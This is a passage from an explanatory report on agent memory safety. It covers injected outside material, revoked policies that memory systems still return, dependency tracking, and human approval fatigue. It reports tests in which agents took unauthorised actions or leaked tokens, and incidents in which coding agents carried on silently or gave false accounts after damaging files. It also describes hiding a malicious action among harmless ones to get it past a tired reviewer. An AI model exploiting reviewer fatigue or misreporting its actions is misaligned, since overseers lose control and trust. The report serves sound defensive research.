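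Li and colleagues tested the prototype over four rounds with a GPT-4o-mini agent. On its own, the agent accepted 74 of 240 unsafe changes. A list of trusted sources reduced this to 24, and the full prototype to none, without blocking any of the 219 legitimate changes that the agent had approved. When the researchers removed the check for shared roots and the check on total change, the number returned to 74. Because they removed the two together, each check's contribution is unclear. The unsafe cases also used the same tricks that these checks are designed to detect, and the researchers call their prototype results preliminary.

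### When nearly everything is unverified

A strict rule can leave most conclusions unverified. If 90% of the entries in a memory store have been checked and the unchecked ones are spread at random, a conclusion that needs ten entries has only a 35% chance of using only checked ones. If half have been checked, a conclusion that needs five has only a 3% chance. Most claims also started as yellow, or unsettled, in Xie and colleagues' quarantine. Once nearly every claim carries the same warning, the warning no longer helps anyone choose between them. Agents may then ignore it, or escalate everything, as they did when Kwon told them to distrust their memory.

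Missing links make this worse, because the software has to assign a status to claims whose premises are unknown. *MemLineage* (2026) proposes a signed record for each memory entry and a graph of which entries derive from which. The proposed system blocks sensitive actions that depend too strongly on outside material, but an algorithm has to estimate how strong each link is.

Louck implemented a policy of this type and tested it on three models. When the software allowed actions with unclear origins, 78% of attacks that passed through the agent's own summary succeeded. When it refused such actions, none of these attacks succeeded, but it also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear. Louck's own design treats everything that goes into a tool call as a premise of the result. This closes the gap and blocked no legitimate actions in the test, but in a long session one outside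 letter could lower the status of much unrelated material.

The more practical response is to make the required status depend on the action. Xu and colleagues let agents read and use outside material but require a recorded confirmation from the user for purchases, password changes and other actions with outside effects. An agent could then include the supplier's letter in a comparison of suppliers but could not place an order based on the letter alone.

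Without any defence, memories written by Qwen2.5-14B led to an unauthorised action in 93% of the researchers' synthetic cases and in 49% of cases adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in agents' tasks. With the labels and the rule in place, there were no unauthorised actions. However, the legitimate test cases were those with a recorded confirmation, which is exactly what the software checked for, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. Louck's test has a similar limitation. The results show that the mechanism works when the labels are correct, but not how often a company would label correctly.

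Checking can also be selective. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes agents that record the reasons for each verdict so they can consult them later. In its main test, this was nearly as safe as checking everything and used 37% fewer verification calls. The gain depends on the agent recording its reasons.

Existing memory systems offer little of this. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found that all the memory systems it reviewed could store and retrieve entries, but none fully supported handling conflicts or checking entries against evidence. Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal this gap. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports that weighing new evidence by its reliability did no better on part of a standard conversation benchmark than keeping the latest statement, because the benchmark rarely contains contradictory evidence from unreliable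 sources. Weighing by reliability did much better on a test with such contradictions.

### Police reports in California

California already separates drafts from official records in police reporting, where some officers use AI tools to draft reports from body-camera audio. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to the website Caribbean Focus, which cites the broadcaster KQED. GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *SB 524* (2025), lists it as Chapter 587 of the state's laws.

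A California Legislature bill analysis defines the "first draft" as the initial document produced solely by AI, and the "official report" as the final version that a police officer signs. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the first draft does not count as the officer's statement, and the police must keep it for as long as they keep the official report. They must also keep an audit trail showing who used the AI and which footage the report drew on.

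According to another analysis from the California Legislature, the official report must name each AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote it in full or in part. The officer must sign it to confirm that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.

The signature changes both fields at once, because the officer vouches for the facts and adopts the text as an official statement. That is reasonable when the officer saw the events, but the law lets the person who prepared the report approve it, and a signature cannot show how carefully anyone read the draft. A manager who approves a supplier usually has no first-hand knowledge of the facts, so her signature would be much weaker evidence that they are right.

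The danger resembles the one in the supplier's case because courts and lawyers rely on police reports long after the event. "Too often, police narratives become the default truth," said Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association in a California Senate press release. The EFF, a digital rights group that supported the bill, argues that keeping the first draft lets judges, defence lawyers and auditors see which parts the officer wrote and which the AI wrote. If the signed report matches the first draft, a defence lawyer can ask the officer what he checked before signing, though an accurate draft would have needed no changes.

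## Revoking a decision and what rests on it

When the security officer revokes her approval of the supplier, the software changes the status of the decision but keeps the record. If an auditor asks next year why agents placed orders in March, the record will show that the approval was in force then. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, found that a memory in which a model rewrote outdated entries answered 42% of questions about the past correctly, compared with 95% to 100% for memories that kept them.

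A search can still find a revoked decision as long as its record exists, so the software has to stop agents from acting on it. The software also has to find the conclusions that agents drew while the decision was in force, which is harder because those conclusions may not mention the decision.

### Three ways to miss a revocation

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep (which uses the same engine), mem0, LangMem and cognee. They loaded each with a revoked policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and passed the retrieved text to an agent that had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new one forbade it. Nine scenarios, nine models and ten trials of each combination gave 810 decisions per setting.

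The policies entered the memory in two ways. In the first, the researchers wrote both records in the system's own format and, where the system allowed it, marked the old one as revoked. (Zep's interface offers no way to do this.) In the second, the system read plain text announcing the change and had to work out for itself that the old policy no longer applied. Three kinds of failure appeared:

| Failure | Where it occurred | What an application can do about it |
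|---|---|---|
| The system never records the revocation | cognee, LangMem and mem0, when they read plain text | Compare the retrieved texts itself |
| The system records it but hides the status from the application | Zep | Compare the retrieved texts itself |
| The system shows the status but returns the record anyway | Graphiti by default, mem0 with its filter switched off | Filter out revoked records at every read |

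The paper's abstract claims that no system enforces revocation by default, which is too strong. By default, mem0 hides records marked as expired, and it returned the old policy only after the researchers switched that filter off. When the researchers inserted the records directly, cognee and LangMem kept no old policy to return. Of the four systems that accepted direct insertion, only Graphiti returned the revoked record by default.

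The results for plain text are worse, and probably closer to what happens when somebody announces a new policy by email. LangMem, mem0 and cognee stored both policies but did not record the revocation in any of the nine scenarios. Graphiti recorded it in four and Zep in six.

### Why the old policy came first

The two setups that returned both records, Graphiti and mem0 without its filter, ranked the revoked policy above its replacement in every scenario. Their search orders records by similarity to the question and ignores status, so the current policy gets no advantage. Shen and colleagues attribute the order to similarity search favouring categorical wording, which is more common in revoked policies ("must be blocked") than in their replacements ("are monitored"). They did not test this explanation, and they wrote all nine pairs of policies themselves, so other wording might reverse the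 order.

The agent then receives the text of both records without their dates or status, so it cannot tell which one applies. Agents took the unsafe action in 44.2% of trials with Graphiti and 42.1% with mem0. The rate ranged from 15% for Grok-4-Fast to 60% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, with GPT-5.5 at 33%. More capable models were not consistently safer, which is unsurprising because better reasoning cannot recover the missing dates.

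The scenario mattered more than the model. Agents chose the unsafe action in 81% of trials when their instructions didn't mention it, and in 12.9% when the instructions forbade it. Most of the unsafe choices made despite a prohibition came from a single scenario about deleting backups. The prohibition may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups of trials also differed in other ways, and a model may refuse to delete audit logs whatever its instructions are.

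Provenance checks do not catch the old policy, because they establish where a record came from, and this one came from the company itself through the proper channel. Louck's separate record of each entry's origin would also let it through, because an entry's origin stays the same when its authority ends. Catching it requires checking that a record is still in force when an agent reads it, a property Shen and colleagues call retrieval-time validity.

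### Filters, warnings and a guard

Shen and colleagues compared several defences on the two setups that returned the marked record:

| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Instruction to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Check that blocks chosen actions if they conflict with current policy | 18.1% |
| Filter that removes revoked records before the agent reads them | 0% |
| The researchers' own guard | 0% |

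The instruction did little because the agent could not tell which fact was superseded. The check on chosen actions did better, but the researchers had given it the text of the revoked policies, which it would not have in practice. The filter's perfect score was nearly inevitable, since without the old policy the agent reads only the one that forbids the action. Even so, a company may need to change only one setting. On identical data, switching off mem0's filter turned 39 of the 81 scenario-model combinations from safe to unsafe, and none from unsafe to safe.

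The guard sits between the agent and any memory system. It first removes records marked as revoked. It then treats two facts as conflicting if they share much of their vocabulary but contain opposite words, different numbers or an unequal count of negations, and it withholds the older one. If it cannot determine which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version settled such cases by search rank. On a memory system that exposed no dates, that version withheld the current policy, kept the revoked one, and raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

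Only the second step can help when the memory has not recorded the revocation or hides it. The results with plain text were modest:

| Memory system | Unsafe actions without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Zep | 44.9% | 38.9% |
| Graphiti | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| cognee | 5.4% | 6.5% |
| mem0, with its filter on and off | 0.6% and 3.0% | 0% |

For mem0, the middle column comes from runs with the ordinary filter, which had no marks to act on. Across all systems in this condition, the guard also withheld 22 of 132 current facts. It did poorly on Zep, which splits a policy into several records and marks only some of them. A company is better off using a memory system that shows each record's status, and having people or software enter revocations explicitly, than relying on a program that guesses from the wording.

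The filter also has to cover every agent that reads the store. In another test on Graphiti, one agent carried out a task, a second reviewed the matter and a third planned the next step. The reviewer had its own question and never saw what the first agent proposed. When the first agent chose the unsafe action, the reviewer chose it too in 96.3% of cases, because its search returned the same revoked policy. Without the first agent's notes in the store, the figure was 81.7%. All three roles apparently ran on the same model in each run, which would also raise agreement. When the researchers filtered every read, none of the agents chose the unsafe action. A manager who asks an assistant to double-check an agent's proposal may get an answer based on the same record that misled the agent.

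### Notes that outlast the policy

The filter's perfect score comes from tests in which agents read the memory but never wrote to it. Shen and colleagues also let an agent that had chosen the unsafe action save its decision to the memory, then gave related tasks to new agents with the filter on. When the agent saved its decision as an explicit record, the new agents chose the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs at the first step and 83.1% at the third.

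The filter had removed the revoked policy as designed. However, the saved decision was a new, unmarked record, even though its only basis was that policy. When the decisions went through Graphiti's ordinary intake instead, the system stored few of them, and only 22 of 358 remained active. The rate of unsafe actions was then 7.5% to 12.8%, much lower but no longer zero.

### Truth maintenance

Computer scientists worked out the logic for this problem decades ago. A truth maintenance system, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, stores the reasons for each belief and gives up the belief when no valid reason is left. Suppose the supplier's approval rests on a security certificate, and the body that issued the certificate revokes it:

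| Record | What it rests on | After the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The supplier holds a valid certificate | The issuer's register | No longer true |
| 2. The supplier meets the security requirements | Record 1 | No longer supported |
| 3. The security officer approves the supplier | Record 2 | Suspended until she decides again |
| 4. Payment of the March invoice | Record 3 and proof of delivery | Stopped if pending, reviewed if already made |
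| 5. The supplier is a registered company | The company register | Unchanged |

Doyle's system labels every belief "in" or "out". A belief is in if all the premises of at least one of its justifications hold. When record 1 goes out, record 2 loses its only justification and goes out too. If an engineer had also tested the supplier's systems, record 2 would have a second justification and would stay in. Record 5 concerns the same supplier but does not depend on the certificate, so it does not change, whereas a program that withdrew everything mentioning the supplier would have removed it.

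The justifications must also lead back to something outside the chain. Otherwise the memory entry, the order and the weekly report in the closed loop would still justify one another after the supplier's letter turned out to be false.

Johan de Kleer's 1986 version stores, for each belief, the sets of assumptions under which it holds. Record 2 might have two such sets, one containing the certificate and the other the engineer's test. If the certificate is revoked, the software removes every set that contains it and keeps the belief as long as one set remains. The same sets show, before anyone revokes a certificate, which beliefs would lose all their support.

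Records 3 and 4 need different treatment because they are not beliefs. The approval is an act of the security officer, and under the rules for status fields no program may revoke it for her. But software can suspend the approval so that agents stop relying on it, and send her the case. She then has to decide only whether the approval should stand without the evidence it was based on. She might renew it because the supplier holds another certificate, or she might revoke it.

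These systems had a great advantage over a pipeline of language models because they were given the justifications. When an agent reads a letter, talks to a user and writes "supplier approved", no record shows which sentences depend on which others unless somebody has arranged for one.

### Why a better reader cannot solve this alone

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* examines this problem with agents that publish software packages and similar objects. Each version of an object either passes verification or fails, according to this rule:

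*pass(v)* = *own(v)* and *pass(u)* for every *u* that *v* rests on

Here *own(v)* means that nothing is wrong with version *v* itself. In one example, a library, grouse, depends on a component, aspen, which depends on a signing key, onyx. All three pass in the first session, and the agent records this in memory. In session 23, the user mentions that the key has been revoked. In session 29, the user asks the agent to publish grouse. The record that grouse passed is still in memory, and it was true when the agent wrote it. The notice about the key names only onyx, so a search for grouse is unlikely to return it.

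Similarly, an agent that looks up the supplier's status will find records that name the supplier, but it may miss the notice if the notice gives only a certificate number.

The paper's proof for such cases compares two memory stores that differ only in whether they contain the notice about the key. If the search for grouse returns the same records from both, and none mentions the key, the agent receives identical input and must behave identically. Publishing grouse is wrong if the store contains the notice, and holding it back is wrong if it doesn't. However well the agent reasons, it can avoid both errors only by verifying grouse again, which is the work the memory was supposed to save.

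The argument assumes that the agent gets only one set of records before it decides. An agent that could search the memory repeatedly might look up what grouse rests on, then what aspen rests on, and reach the notice, if the memory contains those links and the agent thinks to look for them.

In the paper's tests, agents seldom detected outdated verdicts on their own. Agents relying on an outdated verdict published 645 of 657 failing objects when they had no record about the failed object in view, and 199 of 318 when they did. Showing the whole store to both the model that wrote the memory and the agent that read it still let through 25% of the objects with an upstream failure, so a larger window helps but does not solve the problem.

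### Recording the reasons while they are in view

The paper's solution, called Tether, rests on a difference in timing. When an agent records that grouse passed, the list of components is usually in the same conversation, so the reasons are easy to write down. When the key fails weeks later, grouse is out of sight. Tether therefore works in two steps:

1. When a model records a verdict, it also records the exact versions on which the verdict rests.
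2. When an agent retrieves a passing verdict, ordinary software follows these links through the entire store. If anything along the way has failed, has an unsettled verdict or has a newer version on record, the software shows the verdict as unsettled.

The agent then checks the object again. The software recalculates the withdrawal at each reading rather than storing it, so a verdict counts again once everything it depends on stands. When the researchers stored withdrawals permanently, the models that later updated the memory mistook them for statements from the conversation, and the share of failing objects that agents published rose from 0.3% to 2.0%.

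The main test used 60 simulated histories and 2,903 objects, with GPT-6-luna in every role. The middle column below covers objects that failed because something they rest on had failed:

| Memory | Failing objects published | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent verifies everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Plain facts | 62% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
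| Plain facts, with every earlier verdict withdrawn after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Tether's 37% saving over verifying everything came from objects that no failure had affected, which agents checked only 0.15 times on average. A-Mem and Graphiti did fairly well mainly because the agent did not trust them and checked most objects. With plain facts, the error rate rose from 55% one step from the failure to 71% at three or more steps.

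Graphiti is designed to invalidate old facts when new ones contradict them, but a revoked key does not contradict the statement that a library passed. Even when an object that had passed later failed, Graphiti invalidated only 90 of the 184 stored facts recording the pass.

Withdrawing every earlier verdict after any failure was just as safe and needs no links. This may be the better choice for a company that hears of a failure twice a year. In a large company that hears of failures every day, it would amount to verifying everything.

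### When the reasons arrive separately

In the main test, users stated what an object rests on in the same message that asked for its verification. Company records are seldom so tidy. An officer may approve a supplier in January, while the only document linking the approval to a certificate is an email from March. The researchers therefore ran a version in which the two pieces of information arrived in different sessions:

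| When the dependency was stated | Dependencies recorded | Failing objects published |
|---|---|---|
| Together with the verdict | 100% | 0.6% |
| In an earlier session | 84% | 9.4% |
| In a later session | 66% | 22.1% |

Agents published 1 of 370 failing objects when all the links between the object and the failure were on record, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. The model that writes the memory also works with a limited window. If the dependency came before the verdict, the model recorded every link whose description was in view and no others. If the dependency came later, the model often stored the new fact without attaching it to the existing verdict.

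Long chains are the most vulnerable, because one missing link breaks them. If 10% of links were missing at random, 27% of three-link chains would be incomplete.

Weaker models recorded less. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote the memory and acted on it, agents using Tether published 30% of the objects with an upstream failure. The model had missed many links and 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing. GPT-6-luna, the stronger model, also had trouble with casual mentions. In a replay of 24 real security advisories for the programming language Go, it handled all of them correctly when the user forwarded the advisory with a request to re-check the affected versions. When the user pasted the advisory while asking for something else, agents published about two thirds of the directly affected versions, with or without Tether.

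A company can avoid much of this by using forms instead of relying on a model to read conversations. The approval form can require the officer to select the documents she relied on, which links them to the approval from the start. If revocations also come through a form, nobody has to spot them in a chat. Where the links are incomplete and a single mistake is unacceptable, the paper advises verifying everything.

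### What other systems assume

Several related systems differ mainly in what they assume is known. According to *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, MemTX and MemoRepair both repair or rebuild records after their source has failed, but both need someone to have declared the dependencies and to report which record failed. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MemoRepair as assuming complete provenance. That assumption is reasonable for a purchasing system with fixed forms, but much less so for a chat.

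| System | Where the dependencies come from | How the system learns of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| MemTX | Declared in advance | An explicit report |
| MemoRepair | Declared in advance, and complete | An explicit report |
| PACMI | Supplied by the researchers | A model compares new evidence with stored entries |
| TRACE | A model looks for them when an agent returns | A log of changes during the agent's absence |
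| StateGraph | A model proposes and tests them | A model compares new evidence with stored entries |
| Tether | A model records them with the verdict | A model records the failure from the conversation |

PACMI starts with a correct map of dependencies and tests what a system can do with it. It gives each entry one of four states: active, in need of verification, historical only, or superseded. In the supplier's case, the certificate would be superseded, the claim that the supplier meets the requirements would need verification, and the decision based on that claim would become historical.

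PACMI answered 99% of 300 test questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. But when Wang and colleagues switched off the step that carries a change to dependent entries, errors rose only from 3 to 11, a difference that could be chance (*p* = 0.0574). Each test case had just six older memories and room for five entries in the model's context, so the new evidence usually appeared there alongside the affected entries. This fits the argument about limited windows, since following links matters most when the store is far larger than the agent's context window.

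*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with an agent that rejoins a team after an absence, for example with a travel plan made before the team changed the hotel. The system must be able to identify the returning agent with certainty, and it needs a saved copy of the information that agent had when it left and records showing the source of each change since. It distinguishes explicit invalidation, as when a record shows that the hotel was replaced, from implicit invalidation, as when a new destination makes an old train recommendation useless although nobody has mentioned the train. To find implicit invalidation, a model first lists later events that might matter, then examines each pair of event and stored entry.

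On explicit changes, TRACE did slightly worse than a reimplementation of MemTX. On implicit changes, its overall accuracy was 52%, 89% and 54% with three different models, compared with 30%, 62% and 27% for MemTX. MemTX relies on declared dependencies, which this test apparently did not supply, so its low scores are weak evidence of how it would perform with them. TRACE also used about 2.3 times as many tokens as the simpler methods. In a smaller test, TRACE's accuracy fell from 73% to 43% as absences grew longer.

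StateGraph, described in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tries to find dependencies that nobody has stated. It has a model judge whether a conclusion would still hold if a given premise were no longer valid and all other evidence stayed the same. This separates conclusions that rest on the certificate from those that merely concern the same supplier. Like Doyle's system, StateGraph keeps a conclusion that still has independent support. Without that check, its rate of unnecessary withdrawals rose from 5.2% to 21.0%.

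Finding the dependencies was the weak point. The first step proposed only 62.5% of the true ones, so the later steps never examined the rest. The test was also small, with one model and 50 cases written by the researchers, and the same model both proposed and judged the dependencies. Yiqi Wang is the lead author of the papers on PACMI, StateGraph and Tether and a co-author of the one on MemTX, so these systems are not independent confirmation of the approach.

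### From withdrawal to a new answer

After software withdraws a conclusion, an agent could try to work out a new one. *MemShift* tests this step separately from detecting the change. Its memories contain values that a model calculated using a person's own definitions, such as defining an "important contact" as someone with a certain number of one-off meetings within a certain period. After a definition changed, a memory system that never detected the change gave the right value in 7.5% of the affected cases. A system that detected nearly every change and prompted the model to recalculate was right in 6.7%.

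None of the four open-weight models got more than 25% of such values right after any type of change, while ordinary code got at least 91% right. Stronger models did much better with all the evidence. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right in 50% of cases when given a selection of records and in 92% when given every relevant record. An agent that has lost the basis for "supplier approved" should therefore leave the question open, at least until someone has assembled the evidence. Even with the evidence, the agent would lack the authority to replace the approval.

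*MemShift* also shows a gap in any system that tracks only the sources a model cited. A memory of this kind missed 16.9% of the changed values after records were revised and 32.4% after a definition changed, mostly because new records had become relevant later. An approval may similarly rest on the absence of any known security breach. If a breach is reported in May, nothing links the report to the approval, because the report did not exist when the officer signed. To catch this, the software has to watch for new breach reports about the supplier, or the approval needs an expiry date that forces a new review.

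### What revocation cannot undo

Changing a record affects only what agents read afterwards. In another of Shen and colleagues' tests, agents had access to simulated tools, and in nine of 360 undefended runs they sent a secret token somewhere it did not belong. If the token had been real, revoking the policy that misled them would not have brought it back. Revocation also cannot bring back a payment that has left the bank. An agent that read the approval before the officer revoked it may still have it in its context, so the software should check the status again immediately before any irreversible action.

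Whether a past action needs review depends on the date from which the revocation applies. If the issuer ended the certificate on Tuesday because the supplier had stopped paying its fee, Monday's payment rested on a valid approval. If the issuer found that the supplier had forged its documents in January, every payment since then needs review, although nobody at the company did anything wrong at the time. The record therefore needs both the date the premise stopped being true and the date the company found out. Software can use these dates to list the affected payments, but a person has to decide whether to ask for the money back.

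Copies outside the store are even harder to correct, and they multiply the longer a correction takes. The weekly report may be in a dozen inboxes, and a partner company may have imported the list of approved suppliers. When Xu and colleagues moved a memory to another product together with the data it used to detect changes, it worked as well as the original. Without that data, the copy detected no later changes. Xu and colleagues also found that after a person revoked an agent's permission to see certain information, every memory of derived values they measured still leaked some of it. A company can notify the people and systems that received a copy only if it kept a list of them.

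## How many approvals a person can give with attention

Most of the safeguards described so far leave some work for a person. Quarantine produces a list of claims that software could not settle, a draft needs someone with authority to adopt it, and a revocation may leave the security officer with a dozen suspended approvals. Each request is reasonable by itself, but the same few people have to divide their attention among all of them.

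A reviewer's attention can fail in two ways. Approval fatigue is a decline in scrutiny as requests accumulate. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, and it can affect the first request of the day as much as the hundredth. Sending a reviewer fewer requests should reduce fatigue but may do little about automation bias.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

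More approval requests can make a system less safe, because reviewing harmless actions uses up attention that the reviewer will need for dangerous ones later. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes this with a simple model that has three inputs: a list of actions labelled by how dangerous they are, a guard that scores their risk, and a reviewer who becomes less reliable as the workload grows.

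Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Many are deliberately hard to judge, such as a harmless deletion that looks alarming or a disguised destructive command. Fixed rules score the clear cases from 0 to 100, and a language model, Claude Haiku, scores the rest. The software sends every action that scores at or above a threshold to the reviewer and allows the others. Lowering the threshold raises the escalation rate, the share of actions the reviewer has to judge.

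Fatigue enters through the reviewer's reliability *r*, the chance of catching a dangerous action:

*r(ℓ)* = max { 0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*) }

Here *ℓ* is the number of requests so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onward. The reviewer takes no breaks and so never recovers.

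If the guard sends this reviewer all 125 actions, *r* sums to 60.6, equivalent to about 61 careful reviews. If it sends only 80 actions (64%), the sum is 51.6. Sending the other 45 would add nine careful reviews' worth of attention but lower the average attention per request from 65% to 48%. Leaving them out is worthwhile if most of them are safe.

Turan ran the model with the guard's actual scores and found the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through:

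| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan counts 83 actions as dangerous: 52 that need approval and 31 that should be blocked. At a capacity of 25, about 35 of the 83 get through at the best escalation rate and about 47 under full escalation. A careful reviewer might well have approved many of the 52, so these figures measure missing scrutiny rather than damage.

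If the reviewer never tired, the best policy for this guard would be to escalate nearly everything, because Turan weighs a missed catastrophe 50 times as heavily as a needless request. The best rate falls below 100% only because of the assumed fatigue formula, as Turan acknowledges. No people took part in the study, and Turan says the result still has to be tested with real reviewers.

The result also depends on the order of the requests. Even the exhausted reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions, so adding a request at the end of the queue can only help. The harm comes from safe requests that tire the reviewer before the dangerous ones arrive. If the reviewer could take the riskiest requests first, escalating everything would never be worse in this model than escalating less. That isn't possible when an agent waits for an answer before each step, but a person with a batch of finished drafts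 can sort them by risk.

The best rate is also far from safe. A reviewer with a capacity of 10 would still receive 80 requests and miss most of the danger. A company in that position needs a better guard, more reviewers or fewer agents, because adjusting the threshold will not be enough.

An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when a guard escalates 88% of harmless actions, the malicious one has a 40% chance of approval after 50 harmless actions. When the guard escalates 26%, the chance stays at zero until there are about 100 harmless actions.

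Somebody first has to decide which actions are risky, and that decision is partly subjective. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. It labeled 45 safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one.

### What testers let through

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which people did far worse than the model assumes. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study with Claude Code. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it would never run.

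Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused it early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, but part of the drop may come from which testers got that far, since those who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner.

Fatigue explains only some of the failures. Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, whereas these testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands while they were still fresh. They worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at stake, so developers may be more careful on their own projects. But a company that only halved the number of prompts would have little reason to expect attentive reviewers.

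Anthropic ran the experiment to compare people with auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) reviews each action in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through. Anthropic was testing its own product and wanted to make auto mode the default, and it doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for a modest number of false alarms to change the conclusion.

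The testers saw every prompt, including the routine ones, so the experiment can't show how well people would judge a handful of requests that a classifier had selected as risky, which is the arrangement most designers now aim for.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove inattention. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. It is easier to have an opinion about a plan than about a shell command, and a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with a question about the whole task than with one about a single step.

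### Physicians and AI-drafted replies

Experts also miss errors in text about their own subject. A 2025 study by Biro and colleagues examined AI-drafted replies to patients' messages for primary care physicians. Between 13 and 15 of the participants did not adequately correct the errors in the drafts, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. Medical Economics' *pros and cons of ai patient portal messages* reports that most of the physicians missed significant errors, so the sample must have been small.

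*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that in real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and had to edit nearly all of them before sending. But an edited document is weak evidence that somebody checked the facts, because a physician may shorten a draft and make it friendlier without noticing that a statement in it is wrong.

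The physicians' task resembles turning a draft into a decision, because the reply goes out under the physician's name. It is less like answering a stream of permission prompts, so it provides little evidence about fatigue in people who supervise agents. It does suggest that expertise is not enough to catch errors in a draft. The manager who approves suppliers has a harder job than the physicians did, because she has no first-hand knowledge of a supplier's security, while physicians can use their medical training to spot a false sentence about a drug.

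To find out whether drafts increase the total number of errors, researchers would have to compare them with replies that physicians write unaided. A company deciding whether to let agents draft its supplier assessments would need the same comparison.

### What users do about the prompts

Many users avoid the burden by switching the prompts off. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or that had a flaw which could lead to this. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the software approve actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt did not tell the user what the command would do. (Six reports fall into both groups.)

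Attention alone would not have helped with uninformative prompts. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run. The purchasing manager's confirmation prompt is also uninformative because it omits the claim behind the order.

These counts can't show how often approval fails, because people seldom publish reports of accidents that a prompt prevented. Many of the reported incidents also had several causes. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 and weaknesses in the surrounding software to 218.

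Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides figures from ordinary use. People with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

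Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which users first check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, then with experience let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the outset. Interruptions are also not always a sign of supervision. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, but 17% of interruptions came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users who already had the help they needed. The study does not report how many interruptions prevented harm or how many harmful actions went uninterrupted.

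### Approving each step or stepping in

The case for approving every consequential action is strongest where nobody can repair the damage. Zhong and colleagues found some permanent loss in 40% of the incidents whose outcome they could determine. Most users in these reports noticed the harm immediately, so noticing it quickly evidently does not guarantee recovery.

The alternative is to let agents work without asking for approval while people review warnings and results. Anthropic argues that a supervisor must be able to intervene when it matters but doesn't need to approve every action. The practical argument for this is strong, because a coding session can contain hundreds of steps, and people who must approve them all tend to stop reading the prompts or turn them off.

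But somebody still has to notice the exception. In 68% of the incidents where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in another 11% it gave a false account of events. The silent errors that Mazhar and colleagues found triggered no warnings either. Supervising by outcome also requires an outcome that people can see soon. A failed software test appears within minutes, but if a company buys from a supplier that never finished its security review, the orders arrive on time and the reports look good until there is a breach, if there ever is one.

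Both camps think people should review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves, which even the announcement that made auto mode the default recommends. They mainly disagree about the many actions that matter somewhat and that someone could undo with effort.

Zhong and colleagues propose a way to shrink that middle ground. Their file system, YoloFS, holds all of an agent's changes in a separate area. The agent can inspect and undo its own work, and at the end the user reviews the remaining changes together and accepts or discards them. The user has to approve in advance only accesses that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents detected and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes seemed to serve the task, so the agents kept them, leaving the user to reject them. The tests show that these changes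 could still be undone at that point, but they don't show that a tired user would spot them. A company can hold back a purchase order in the same way, but only until the supplier receives it.

### Whether supervising agents erodes skill

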